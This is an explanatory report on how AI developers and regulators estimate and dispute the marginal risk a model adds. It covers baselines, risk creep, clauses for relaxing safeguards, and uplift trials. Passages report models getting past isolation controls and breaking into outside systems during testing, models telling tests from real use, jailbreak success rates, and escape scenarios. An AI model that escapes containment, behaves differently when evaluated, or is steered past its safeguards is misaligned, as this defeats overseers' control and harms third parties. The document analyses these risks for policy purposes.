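# How AI developers and regulators settle disputes over the risk a model adds

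## What is marginal risk, and why do developers and regulators argue about it?

Marginal risk is the risk that an AI model adds to the risk that would exist without it. Companies that build the most capable models use the idea when they decide whether to release a model and how strong its safeguards should be. Governments use it when they decide whether to intervene. Developers and regulators can disagree about marginal risk even when they have the same test results, because they have to estimate what the risk would be without the model, which nobody can observe.

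In a hypothetical case, a company releases a new model that normally refuses to help people break into computers. A user gets past the refusal and gives the model the source code of a popular program, and the model finds a flaw that an attacker could exploit. A government agency learns of this and wants the model withdrawn. The company's engineers then give the same code to two older models that anyone can already use, and both find the flaw. The company concludes that its model has added nothing. The agency answers that the protections failed, and that the older models might miss the next flaw. Neither side has said anything false. Anthropic made an argument close to the company's in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), written on the day an order forced it to switch off two of its Claude models.

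Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta run many of the tests in these disputes. They also publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they do if they find them. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also test models. Three US states and the European Union now have statutes on the most capable models, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, and regulators enforce them. Other authorities act under older powers. For example, the order against Anthropic was an export-control directive from the Commerce Department, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted. Security agencies may know things about likely attackers that they will not publish. Outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR,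 test models but don't build them, and sometimes researchers at another company report the awkward finding.

### The formula and its missing half

Absolute risk is the total risk in the world once the model is in use, whatever its source. *CENTRY*, a 2026 proposal for regulating AI through "risk budgets", offers a usable definition of risk itself: *CENTRY* (2026) equates it with the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period. To compute it, an analyst lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the probability of each by the harm it would do, and adds up the results. Marginal risk, which some writers call counterfactual risk, is then a subtraction:

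**added risk = risk with the model − risk without the model**

Suppose a country would suffer 100 serious computer break-ins next year if the model were not released, and 103 if it were. The absolute risk is 103 break-ins and the marginal risk is 3. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase as an amount of harm rather than a percentage, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

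Nobody can observe the risk without the model, so it has to be estimated. After release, officials can count the break-ins that happen, but not those that would have happened without the model, and before release they can't count either. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out one way to make the estimate. Analysts break an attack into steps and use historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies to estimate each step for attackers who have no language model. After a specialist in the field reviews the figures, the analysts consider what changes when the attackers have a model. The procedure works less well for scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control, because these have no history without AI to start from.

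A small error in the baseline can greatly change the estimate of added risk. If the true figure without the model is 98 break-ins instead of 100, the model has added 5 rather than 3, and if it is 102, the model has added only 1. In both cases, an error of about two per cent in the baseline changes the result by two thirds. Many disputes take place without numbers like these. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded review of company policies, gave Microsoft's framework 0% for published risk models because it found no evidence that the company had one for any of its risk areas.

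Even so, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider marginal risk generally easier to measure than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little data for computing their total probability. But an experimenter can give the model to one group of people, withhold it from another, and learn something about the difference it makes without knowing how many attackers there are in the world.

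### Capability, safeguards and risk

Much of the confusion in these arguments comes from treating a model's capability, its safeguards and the resulting risk as the same thing. Capability is what the model can do without safeguards. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and access limits that keep people from using a dangerous capability. Risk depends on both, and on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to do harm and how well their targets defend themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment with more than 100 contributing experts, gives examples of such defences: companies that make DNA to order can screen the sequences customers request, and firms can divide their networks so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest.

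In the invented case, the company was talking about capability (older models find the flaw too) and the agency about safeguards (the refusal failed). Both could be right. A broken safeguard does little damage if what it blocked is freely available elsewhere. But a model that matches its rivals at finding one flaw may be far better than them at finding others, in which case the broken safeguard matters a great deal.

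Company policies try to separate what a model can do from the risk of releasing it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, described the usual arrangement in a 2025 report. A capability threshold marks an ability that could enable extreme harm if the company deployed the model without further safeguards. A separate deployment threshold determines whether the risk is acceptable with safeguards in place. A model can cross the capability threshold and still qualify for release, so crossing it is not enough to show how dangerous the model would be once released.

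### Five places where honest parties part

A company and an agency that are both honest and hold the same documents may still disagree about the baseline, meaning the situation without the model. A model that reads code and identifies the flaw in it adds a good deal compared with search engines and textbooks, but it may add nothing compared with the models already on sale. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent in specifying which comparison they use.

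Even when developers and regulators agree on the baseline, they can still dispute how capable a model is. Two models that both find the same simple flaw may not be equally capable. Developers struggle to measure even their own models. Williams and colleagues recall that in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections while still unsure whether the model had reached the threshold that required them. For a rival's model, a company may have only published scores, which can be incomplete, flattering or from a different test. Newer models also increasingly distinguish a test from real use, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). This makes a low score on a dangerous task weaker evidence of limited capability than it used to be.

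Developers and regulators can also disagree about safeguards while citing the same measurements. In November 2025 the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that one common kind of attack on models was succeeding less often over time, but that sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, still got past safeguards around half the time. A developer can fairly cite the first finding and an agency the second. How much the successful attacks matter depends on what the safeguards were blocking. A jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) that exposes one narrow behaviour is a smaller failure than one that unlocks a wide range of them.

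No test can determine how much added risk is acceptable. Two people may agree that a model will cause three more break-ins a year and disagree about whether its benefits justify them. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that in established risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses anything. The AI companies' policies have been vaguer. In their 2025 versions, OpenAI's framework allowed weaker safeguards in some circumstances if the change did not "meaningfully" increase the risk of severe harm, and Anthropic's referred to an increase that would be "small". Williams and colleagues point out that someone would have to establish what a meaningful increase is. The Frontier Model Forum itself says that the final judgement about acceptable risk needs public debate and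 cannot rest with developers alone. Small increases also add up. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 2%, the total rises by about 22%.

Finally, the parties have to settle who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is inconclusive, which it usually is. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, found little rigorous evidence of added risk from the models of their day and held that "more rigorous analysis will be required to ground policy interventions". On that view, inconclusive evidence counts against restricting a model. The opposite view favours caution because some harms cannot be undone. The Frontier Model Forum gives this as a reason for preventive measures, including limits on deployment, against risks that have yet to materialise. The parties can therefore agree that there is no evidence a model adds risk and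 still disagree about whether to release it or wait.

### How the idea entered AI policy

Engineers compared risks in this way long before AI companies did. Williams and colleagues cite GAMAB, a principle in European transport regulation whose French initials stand for "globally at least as good". It requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This kind of comparison became prominent in AI policy in late 2023, during a dispute about open-weight models. Anyone can download these models' parameters, so the developer cannot take back a release. Some researchers had warned that such models would help people make weapons or run scams. In October 2023, a US executive order asked the Commerce Department to report on the matter, which it did in 2024. In a December 2023 brief for policymakers considering restrictions, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the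 critical question was how much risk open models added compared with closed models or older technology such as search engines.

Two months later Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned that question into a procedure of six steps, adapted from the way computer security specialists analyse threats. They worked through it for a danger much like the one in the invented case, the use of open models to search software for flaws:

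1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or states.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models. Attackers already had automated tools, among them "fuzzers", which look for flaws by feeding a program unexpected input.
3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders could run the same tools first and repair what they found, and many firms paid outsiders to report flaws.
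4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The authors knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search with an open model.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against whatever is new. Language models could improve the defenders' tools too, and defenders have better access to their own systems.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance towards attackers.

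They judged the marginal risk to be low. As an example, they gave a short piece of flawed code in which ChatGPT, a closed system, and Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, both found the same error. The same six steps gave the opposite result for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, the models ran on ordinary phones and laptops, and plausible defences were hard to find. The framework was therefore not biased towards release.

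The finding of low marginal risk from software flaws dates from early 2024 and applies to models of the Llama 2 generation. It also depended on the assumptions in step six. Two years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described AI agents that find previously unknown flaws. The same agents help defenders fix flaws, so this change alone doesn't show whether attackers or defenders have gained, but an analyst today would have to redo the assessment.

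Kapoor and colleagues also assessed seven earlier studies against the six steps, each on a different kind of misuse, and judged the analysis incomplete in six. Hazell's 2023 study of personalised scam e-mails did not examine whether open models would help people get past the filters in e-mail services and operating systems. Musser's work on disinformation showed that models made propaganda cheaper to write but left out the cost of spreading it, which is probably larger. Seger and colleagues, discussing malicious software, did not compare the risk with what an attacker could find online or extract from a closed model. Gopal and colleagues studied whether open models would give untrained people access to pandemic viruses, but did not compare the models with information already on the internet. Only Thiel and colleagues' study of computer-generated child abuse images covered every step. They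 measured how common such images were on the relevant forums, traced most of them to one family of open models, and examined why the available defences fell short.

In a post about the paper, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) called one MIT study a "cautionary tale" of analysis without a comparison, and said that researchers without a clear method could end up "talking past each other". Kapoor and colleagues said that an incomplete study could still be right about the risk, but could not by itself demonstrate an increase. They also acknowledged that their framework cannot weigh a model's benefits against its added risk, or cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

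The idea still entered policy quickly. In January 2025, the first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a "high-level consensus" that officials should judge open release by its marginal risk. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to their competitors' models. The comparison had shifted from open versus closed release to any new model versus everything already on the market. But according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations as of November 2026 still did not systematically compare models with existing tools and rival systems.

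## What should a model be compared with?

A claim about marginal risk is incomplete without a baseline. Suppose a new model can guide someone with a biology degree through eight of the ten steps needed to make a dangerous virus. The same person can complete two steps with only a search engine, three with the best models of 2023, six with the developer's previous model, and eight with a rival's current model. Depending on the baseline, the new model adds six steps, five, two or none, and all four figures are correct. A developer that wants to release the model has reason to compare it with the rival's model, while an agency that wants to stop the release has reason to compare it with the search engine.

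### The candidate baselines

Analysts use a no-AI baseline to estimate how much danger AI as a whole adds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this baseline to cybercrime. In one scenario, criminals enter a small company's network through a flaw in an internet-facing application and then extort the company. The paper estimates each risk factor twice, first assuming that attackers get no significant benefit from AI and then assuming that they all use it fully. Experimenters often use internet search as a simpler stand-in for a world without AI. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), studies of weapons and hacking ability typically compare a model, explicitly or implicitly, with what people can find through internet search. This comparison is easy to run, but officials can't use it to determine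 whether withdrawing one model would make anyone safer, because all the other models would remain.

A baseline set at a past date shows how far the danger has grown since then. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective July 8, 2026) uses one in a capability threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it for work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote defines "otherwise" as a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. A past baseline can mislead because the world also changes for reasons unconnected with AI. If laboratory equipment becomes cheaper, attacks become easier, and an analyst who compares today with 2023 will wrongly attribute that added danger to the models. To avoid this error, the analyst has to imagine today's world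 with only 2023's models.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is useful more narrowly, for deciding whether an update needs new tests or stronger safeguards. Williams and colleagues cite the UK AISI's 2024 evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an example. Anthropic applies a similar test to its publications, and must publish a new analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public. The method is limited because, if the predecessor was too dangerous, an equally capable successor is too.

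Comparing a model with a rival's best model comes closest to the decision a company faces, because it estimates what would happen if this one release did not go ahead and everything else did. That makes the comparison hard to dismiss, although other industries seldom reason this way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They find a partial parallel in biosecurity. One more laboratory working with a virus that many laboratories already hold may add little risk, but those laboratories operate under strict regulation.

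*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* asks whether this baseline should include the company's own earlier models or only its competitors'. If its own models count, a company can raise the baseline for its next model by releasing a more dangerous one now. The paper also asks whether models that competitors are expected to release should count. If they do, every company could justify recklessness by predicting that the others will be reckless.

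Some developers also compare a model's performance with that of humans. This measures capability by showing whether the model could stand in for an expert at a given task. To assess risk, someone must also estimate how many would-be attackers lack an expert.

Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reduces the choice to two baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with 2023-level technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers' policies are inconsistent about the baseline, so "low marginal risk" in two companies' reports can refer to different quantities. A single company may also use both. The Frontier Model Forum described how Anthropic's 2025 policy used a fixed 2023 baseline to assess a model before safeguards, but allowed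 rivals' conduct to influence which safeguards the company required. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers specify their baseline, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and be ready to reduce the combined risk from all models by the time it becomes unacceptable.

### How small increases add up

That last recommendation addresses a problem with moving baselines. Suppose the chance of a serious attack in any year is 1.0% before the first of a series of models comes out. Competing developers take turns releasing models, and each release adds 0.2 percentage points. The rule is that no model may add more than 0.5 points. In one version of the rule, developers measure the increase from the level of risk after the latest rival's release. In the other, they always measure it from the original 1.0%.

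| Release | Yearly chance of an attack | Increase over the latest rival | Increase over the fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.2% | 0.2 points: passes | 0.2 points: passes |
| 2nd | 1.4% | 0.2 points: passes | 0.4 points: passes |
| 3rd | 1.6% | 0.2 points: passes | 0.6 points: fails |
| 10th, if all go ahead | 3.0% | 0.2 points: passes | 2.0 points: fails |

With the fixed baseline, the third release fails. With the moving baseline, all ten releases pass and the chance of an attack triples, even though every developer has measured correctly and obeyed the rule. The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual rise "risk creep", and Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk grows across the industry without anyone detecting it.

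Tightening the limit on each release would not fix this, because developers can take smaller steps. A single model that adds 0.6 points fails under either version of the rule, but three releases that reach the same ability in steps of 0.2 points all pass against the moving baseline. More competitors would also take more steps in a year. A cap on the total increase per year would solve the problem, but someone would have to divide the allowance among the developers.

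The fixed baseline also has problems. In the example, the third developer adds as much risk as each of the first two, but only the third has to stop. If it does and a fourth developer ignores the rule, the third loses business and the risk rises anyway. Worse, a single irresponsible release could raise the yearly chance to 2.0%, and every careful developer would then fail the test, even with a model that added no risk. The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that a fixed standard could handicap a developer whose rivals proceed with weaker safeguards, and that companies might be unable to keep to such a standard without industry-wide or international rules.

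A fixed baseline can therefore show that the total risk has become too high, but it doesn't identify which model to restrict. A moving baseline measures one model's contribution but not the total, so an authority that wants to control both needs both measurements. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a compromise in which each developer commits to safety standards at least as strict as the prevailing ones and shares enough information for others to do the same. This would discourage developers from undercutting one another's standards, but it would not stop the drift shown in the table, since all ten developers could have equally strict safeguards while their models became more capable.

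### Permission to follow a weaker rival

Besides comparing their models with rivals' models, several developers have policies that allow them to relax safeguards when a rival with a similar model has weaker ones. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London, traced how these clauses developed up to October 2025.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only if a reckless actor seemed likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this exception. It might now also lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. In return it promised to acknowledge the overall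 risk and to press the US government for regulation. The Frontier Model Forum records that Anthropic also promised to keep its safeguards more conservative than the other developer's.

OpenAI added a similar clause on rivals to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Ordinarily, the company does not deploy a model rated "High" for a dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and for a model rated "Critical" it also requires safeguards during development. The clause lets OpenAI relax these requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share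 information to support that claim. These conditions look demanding, but a company can be more protective than a rival with almost no safeguards and still have very weak ones.

Google DeepMind revised its wording in February 2025 and again in September. In February it wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In September it removed that sentence but kept a provision about security levels, the protections against outsiders stealing a model. The February version had allowed lower security for a model no more capable than widely available ones "that have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The September version compared the model with publicly available models that had weaker security, so the test depended on how well the other models were protected instead of on their record of harm.

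Read literally, Meta's February 2025 framework takes the most radical approach, because a model reaches its critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies release equally capable models on the same day, and either model would be enough for an attacker. If one model were removed, the attacker could still use the other, so neither crosses the threshold, even though the attack would be impossible without at least one of them. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice. Microsoft includes existing open-weight models in its baseline. Amazon compares its models with publicly available research and tools such as internet search, which might include other companies' models.

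### What changed in 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with what Anthropic (2026) calls a "comprehensive rewrite". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had committed in earlier versions to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The new policy makes the old exception part of its basic structure by separating what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers do not.

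In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi criticised the policy's main change as the end of a commitment not to release potentially unsafe models even if someone else had done so first. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite by an Anthropic insider, answers that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The two accounts are compatible, since Anthropic ended a commitment that it had reserved the right to change.

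Anthropic also added new obligations. In regular risk reports, it must now analyse the absolute risk that remains for each type of threat after its safeguards. It must acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the company's marginal contribution is small. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must report how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors and how far that comparison influenced the decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and its efforts to secure regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body in Anthropic's governance, must approve the risk report in addition to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

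Under the policy, a comparison with rivals can also make Anthropic stricter. This applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or that accompany a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment until it can. If all the competitors at that level have strong protections, Anthropic must match or exceed them. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not know enough to tell whether a scenario applies, and will have to use its judgement.

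OpenAI continued to apply its Preparedness Framework during 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document tied to legal requirements, says the company will keep using the older framework for its own approach to the most serious risks. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, the first time the company had given any model that rating, and required stronger safeguards. By then OpenAI had announced that the Preparedness Framework would change. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on September 28, described work on a new framework for training. OpenAI aims to have structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before any major training run of a certain kind continues. Making such an argument requires a developer to defend the safety of its own system, which is a different task from showing that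 a rival's system is no safer.

Google revised its framework again in September 2026. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company raised the security level for three kinds of dangerous capability and introduced tiers to track models that approach its red lines for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The higher security level contrasts with the 2025 provision that allowed lower security when comparable models were less secure.

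### When would relaxing safeguards add no risk?

The clauses rest on the idea that a safeguard does little good if people can get the same help elsewhere. To act on that idea, a company has to know that a rival's model is as capable, and its safeguards as weak, as the company thinks. Williams and colleagues explain why the strength of a rival's safeguards is especially hard to establish. Companies keep some safeguards secret for security or commercial reasons, and outsiders who test a model's behaviour may miss measures that its developer took before release. Two companies may also use different techniques that work equally well. Companies don't appear to have rigorous methods even for judging their own safeguards.

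If a company comparing its model with a rival's overestimates the rival's capabilities or underestimates the rival's safeguards, it may relax its own protections without good reason. If it makes the opposite errors, it keeps the protections it has. A company under competitive pressure is also more likely to make the first kind of error, because relaxing protections saves it money.

Even with perfect information, the total risk of deliberate misuse stays the same only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues list three: attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. To see how much the first two matter, suppose that 1,000 people a year try to use a popular model for attacks, and its safeguards stop all of them. If 60% know that a rival's less protected model would help and 80% of those manage to switch,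 480 people continue and 520 give up, so the popular model's safeguards still prevent more than half of the attempts. If both figures rise to 95%, about 900 people continue and the safeguards stop only about 100.

Williams and colleagues consider both conditions questionable. A would-be attacker may know only the most famous chatbot. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but moving from an online service to an open-weight model can require computing equipment and technical skill. A professional hacking group is likely to come close to the 95% case and a lone amateur to fall well short of it, so the same relaxation could matter much more for one threat than for another.

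They think the third condition is unlikely to hold. Models have different strengths, and one that is good at planning an intrusion may complement another that is good at writing code. An attacker who already has the rival's model can therefore gain from a second one, even if the two have similar overall scores. This also weakens the comparison behind a developer's claim that its model adds no risk, because testing each model alone does not measure what an attacker could do with both.

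The argument fails more clearly for accidents, in which a model harms people who never meant to misuse it. Williams and colleagues mention bad health advice, help with suicide attempts and damage to users' mental health. Suppose a rival's chatbot has 10 million users and seriously harms one in a million of them each year, or ten people. A larger company has 100 million users, and its safeguards hold the rate to one in ten million, which is also ten people. If the larger company drops to the rival's standard, its own cases rise to 100 and the total goes from 20 to 110. The larger company's users are no safer because the rival's chatbot exists. A marginal-risk argument that works for weapons advice does not apply to harms that grow with the number of people exposed.

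A similar problem arises with systems that might escape human control. Williams and colleagues suppose that one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping and point out that a second could double the risk. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99% with two such models and about 9.6% with ten. But developers use similar methods, so the chances may not be independent. If every model would fail in the same circumstances, the total stays nearer 1%. The total could also be higher than if the chances were independent, since escaped systems might exchange code and strategies.

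Courts in some jurisdictions have already rejected a version of the marginal argument. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who is employed at five asbestos mines over a career, when exposure at any two would be enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway because of the others. Some courts would still hold every mine liable, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for a harm that all of them helped to cause. An AI company that relaxes its safeguards would also struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because it had already recognised the risk and guarded against it. Williams and colleagues offer this as an analogy, not a full legal analysis.

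### The case that one company can achieve little alone

Google DeepMind wrote in September 2025 that some safety measures benefit society much less if only one company adopts them, and OpenAI's framework makes a similar point about rivals that release dangerous models without safeguards. Anthropic goes furthest, arguing that if one developer paused to improve safety while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

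The reply is most persuasive when the risk is theft. If ten companies hold equally dangerous models and nine guard them well, a foreign intelligence service will try to steal from the tenth. The service needs only one copy, is well informed and can easily change targets, so the conditions about awareness and switching largely hold. This may be why Google DeepMind's narrower provision concerned security levels. Williams and colleagues read the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly. On their reading, it appears to allow comparison with open models when a company decides on security, but it is unclear whether it allows this for other safeguards.

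Safeguards also take money and time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimated that its new monitoring consumed computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the company used to run the monitored models. A competitor that skips such monitoring can spend the difference on a better product. But Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff and prepare a company for later regulation.

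During an internal test, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Without waiting for its competitors, OpenAI then paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. The danger came from OpenAI's own systems, so the company could reduce it by acting alone. The claim that unilateral safeguards achieve little is therefore much weaker for this kind of risk than for theft.

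A company has to take its rivals' behaviour as given, but a government that can bind several developers at once can remove the weaker rival from the baseline by regulating it too. If Anthropic and a competitor each argue that restricting one of them would be pointless while the other carries on, an authority with power over both can accept both arguments and restrict both companies. The collective-action argument therefore supports common rules at least as well as it supports letting each company relax its precautions. Anthropic holds that third parties should ultimately govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among the leading companies, together with government intervention, so that safety keeps pace with capabilities.

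However, a government may have no authority over a foreign developer's models, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Those models stay in the baseline whatever a regulator decides.

### Open models and the speed of change

Because an open release is permanent, its developer has to consider what other people will turn the model into. OpenAI tried to do this in 2025 before it released its gpt-oss open-weight models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used "malicious fine-tuning", which is further training aimed at harmful abilities, to make a dangerous version of the model. For biology, OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on "capture the flag" exercises, in which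 the player has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It then compared the result with other companies' open models and with closed ones.

The altered model performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold in both fields. Compared with existing open models, it might have slightly increased what was possible in biology, but it did not substantially advance the state of the art. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

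The two comparisons support different conclusions. The result against o3 suggests that the model was below a level OpenAI had defined in advance, which doesn't depend on what other developers have released. The result against other open models shows only that gpt-oss added little to what they could already do. A developer that later repeats the second test will include gpt-oss among the existing models, so any small increase from its own model will come on top of the increase from gpt-oss. In March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* had called it a "slippery slope" to make open releases depend on comparison with earlier open releases. The study's worst case was also limited by what OpenAI's researchers could do at the time, and people who download the model can keep improving it with later methods.

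A baseline of open models also changes as those models improve. Suppose downloadable models trail the leading closed ones by six months in hacking ability. A company that releases a leading closed model in April can truthfully claim that no downloadable model matches it, but by November that may be false. The company's safeguards would still have mattered, because they would have given defenders about six months to find and fix flaws before anyone could download the same ability. An assessment of marginal hacking risk therefore needs a date, and an authority that takes several months over a case may have to repeat the comparison before it decides.

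The choice of baseline also affects how effective a precaution looks. Suppose a developer removes material about cyberattacks from the training data of a new open-weight model to limit misuse. The model scores 80% on a hacking test. It would have scored 90% without the precaution, and its predecessor scored 30%. The new model therefore scores 10 points lower than the version the developer could have released, but 50 points higher than the model it replaces.

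## What evidence shows how much a model adds?

Much of the evidence on how far a model departs from the chosen baseline comes from uplift trials and replication tests. In an uplift trial, some people work with the model and others work without it. In a replication test, rival models get the same task. Analysts also try to estimate harm from scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a set way of marking the answers. These methods measure different things, so a model can look dangerous by one and harmless by another.

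### How an uplift trial works

Uplift trials borrow their design from medicine. The experimenters usually proceed as follows:

1. They choose a harmless or purely written task that calls on the same skills as the dangerous activity.
2. They recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about.
3. They assign these people at random to a group with the model or a control group without it, so that the abler ones don't all end up on one side.
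4. They give both groups the same time and materials.
5. Graders who don't know who had the model score the results.
6. The experimenters divide the success rate with the model by the success rate without it. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 2 means that twice as many people succeeded.

The control group normally has the internet, which Anthropic calls the most easily accessible alternative to a model, so these trials measure uplift over a pre-AI baseline. To measure what a model adds beyond rival models, a trial would need another group that used those models, and none of the trials described below had one.

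Few developers run human uplift trials. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* credited only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with one, although OpenAI had published one for GPT-4 in 2024.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest trial so far in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked four hours a day in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their five tasks ranged from measuring small amounts of liquid to growing cells and producing a harmless virus, and together represented the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received only the goals, so they had to work out the methods and pick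 the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The control group of 76 people could use search engines, textbooks and videos, but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Before the trial began, the researchers registered its main outcome, which was completing the three core tasks. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

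Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The difference was not significant.

Other measures favoured the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant, though excluding the others weakens the protection random assignment gives against bias. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They also used it to estimate the probability that AI helped at all, which was about 85%.

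The trial measured how much mid-2025 AI as a whole helped beginners. Participants could switch freely between three companies' products, so the trial can't isolate any single model's contribution.

### Why the same result can support both sides

The main result rests on nine successes, and a confidence interval shows how little nine successes can establish. The interval is the range of true ratios that are reasonably compatible with the data. A standard method works with the logarithm of the ratio:

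**ratio = (4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) = 0.79**

**standard error of its logarithm = √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.65**

**95% interval = 0.79 × e^(±1.96 × 0.65) = 0.22 to 2.83**

Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts and got a similar interval, 0.24 to 2.62. If 66 of every 1,000 novices would succeed with only the internet, then by the simpler calculation the data are compatible with about 15 to 186 succeeding with AI, so AI might have cut their success by about three quarters or nearly tripled it.

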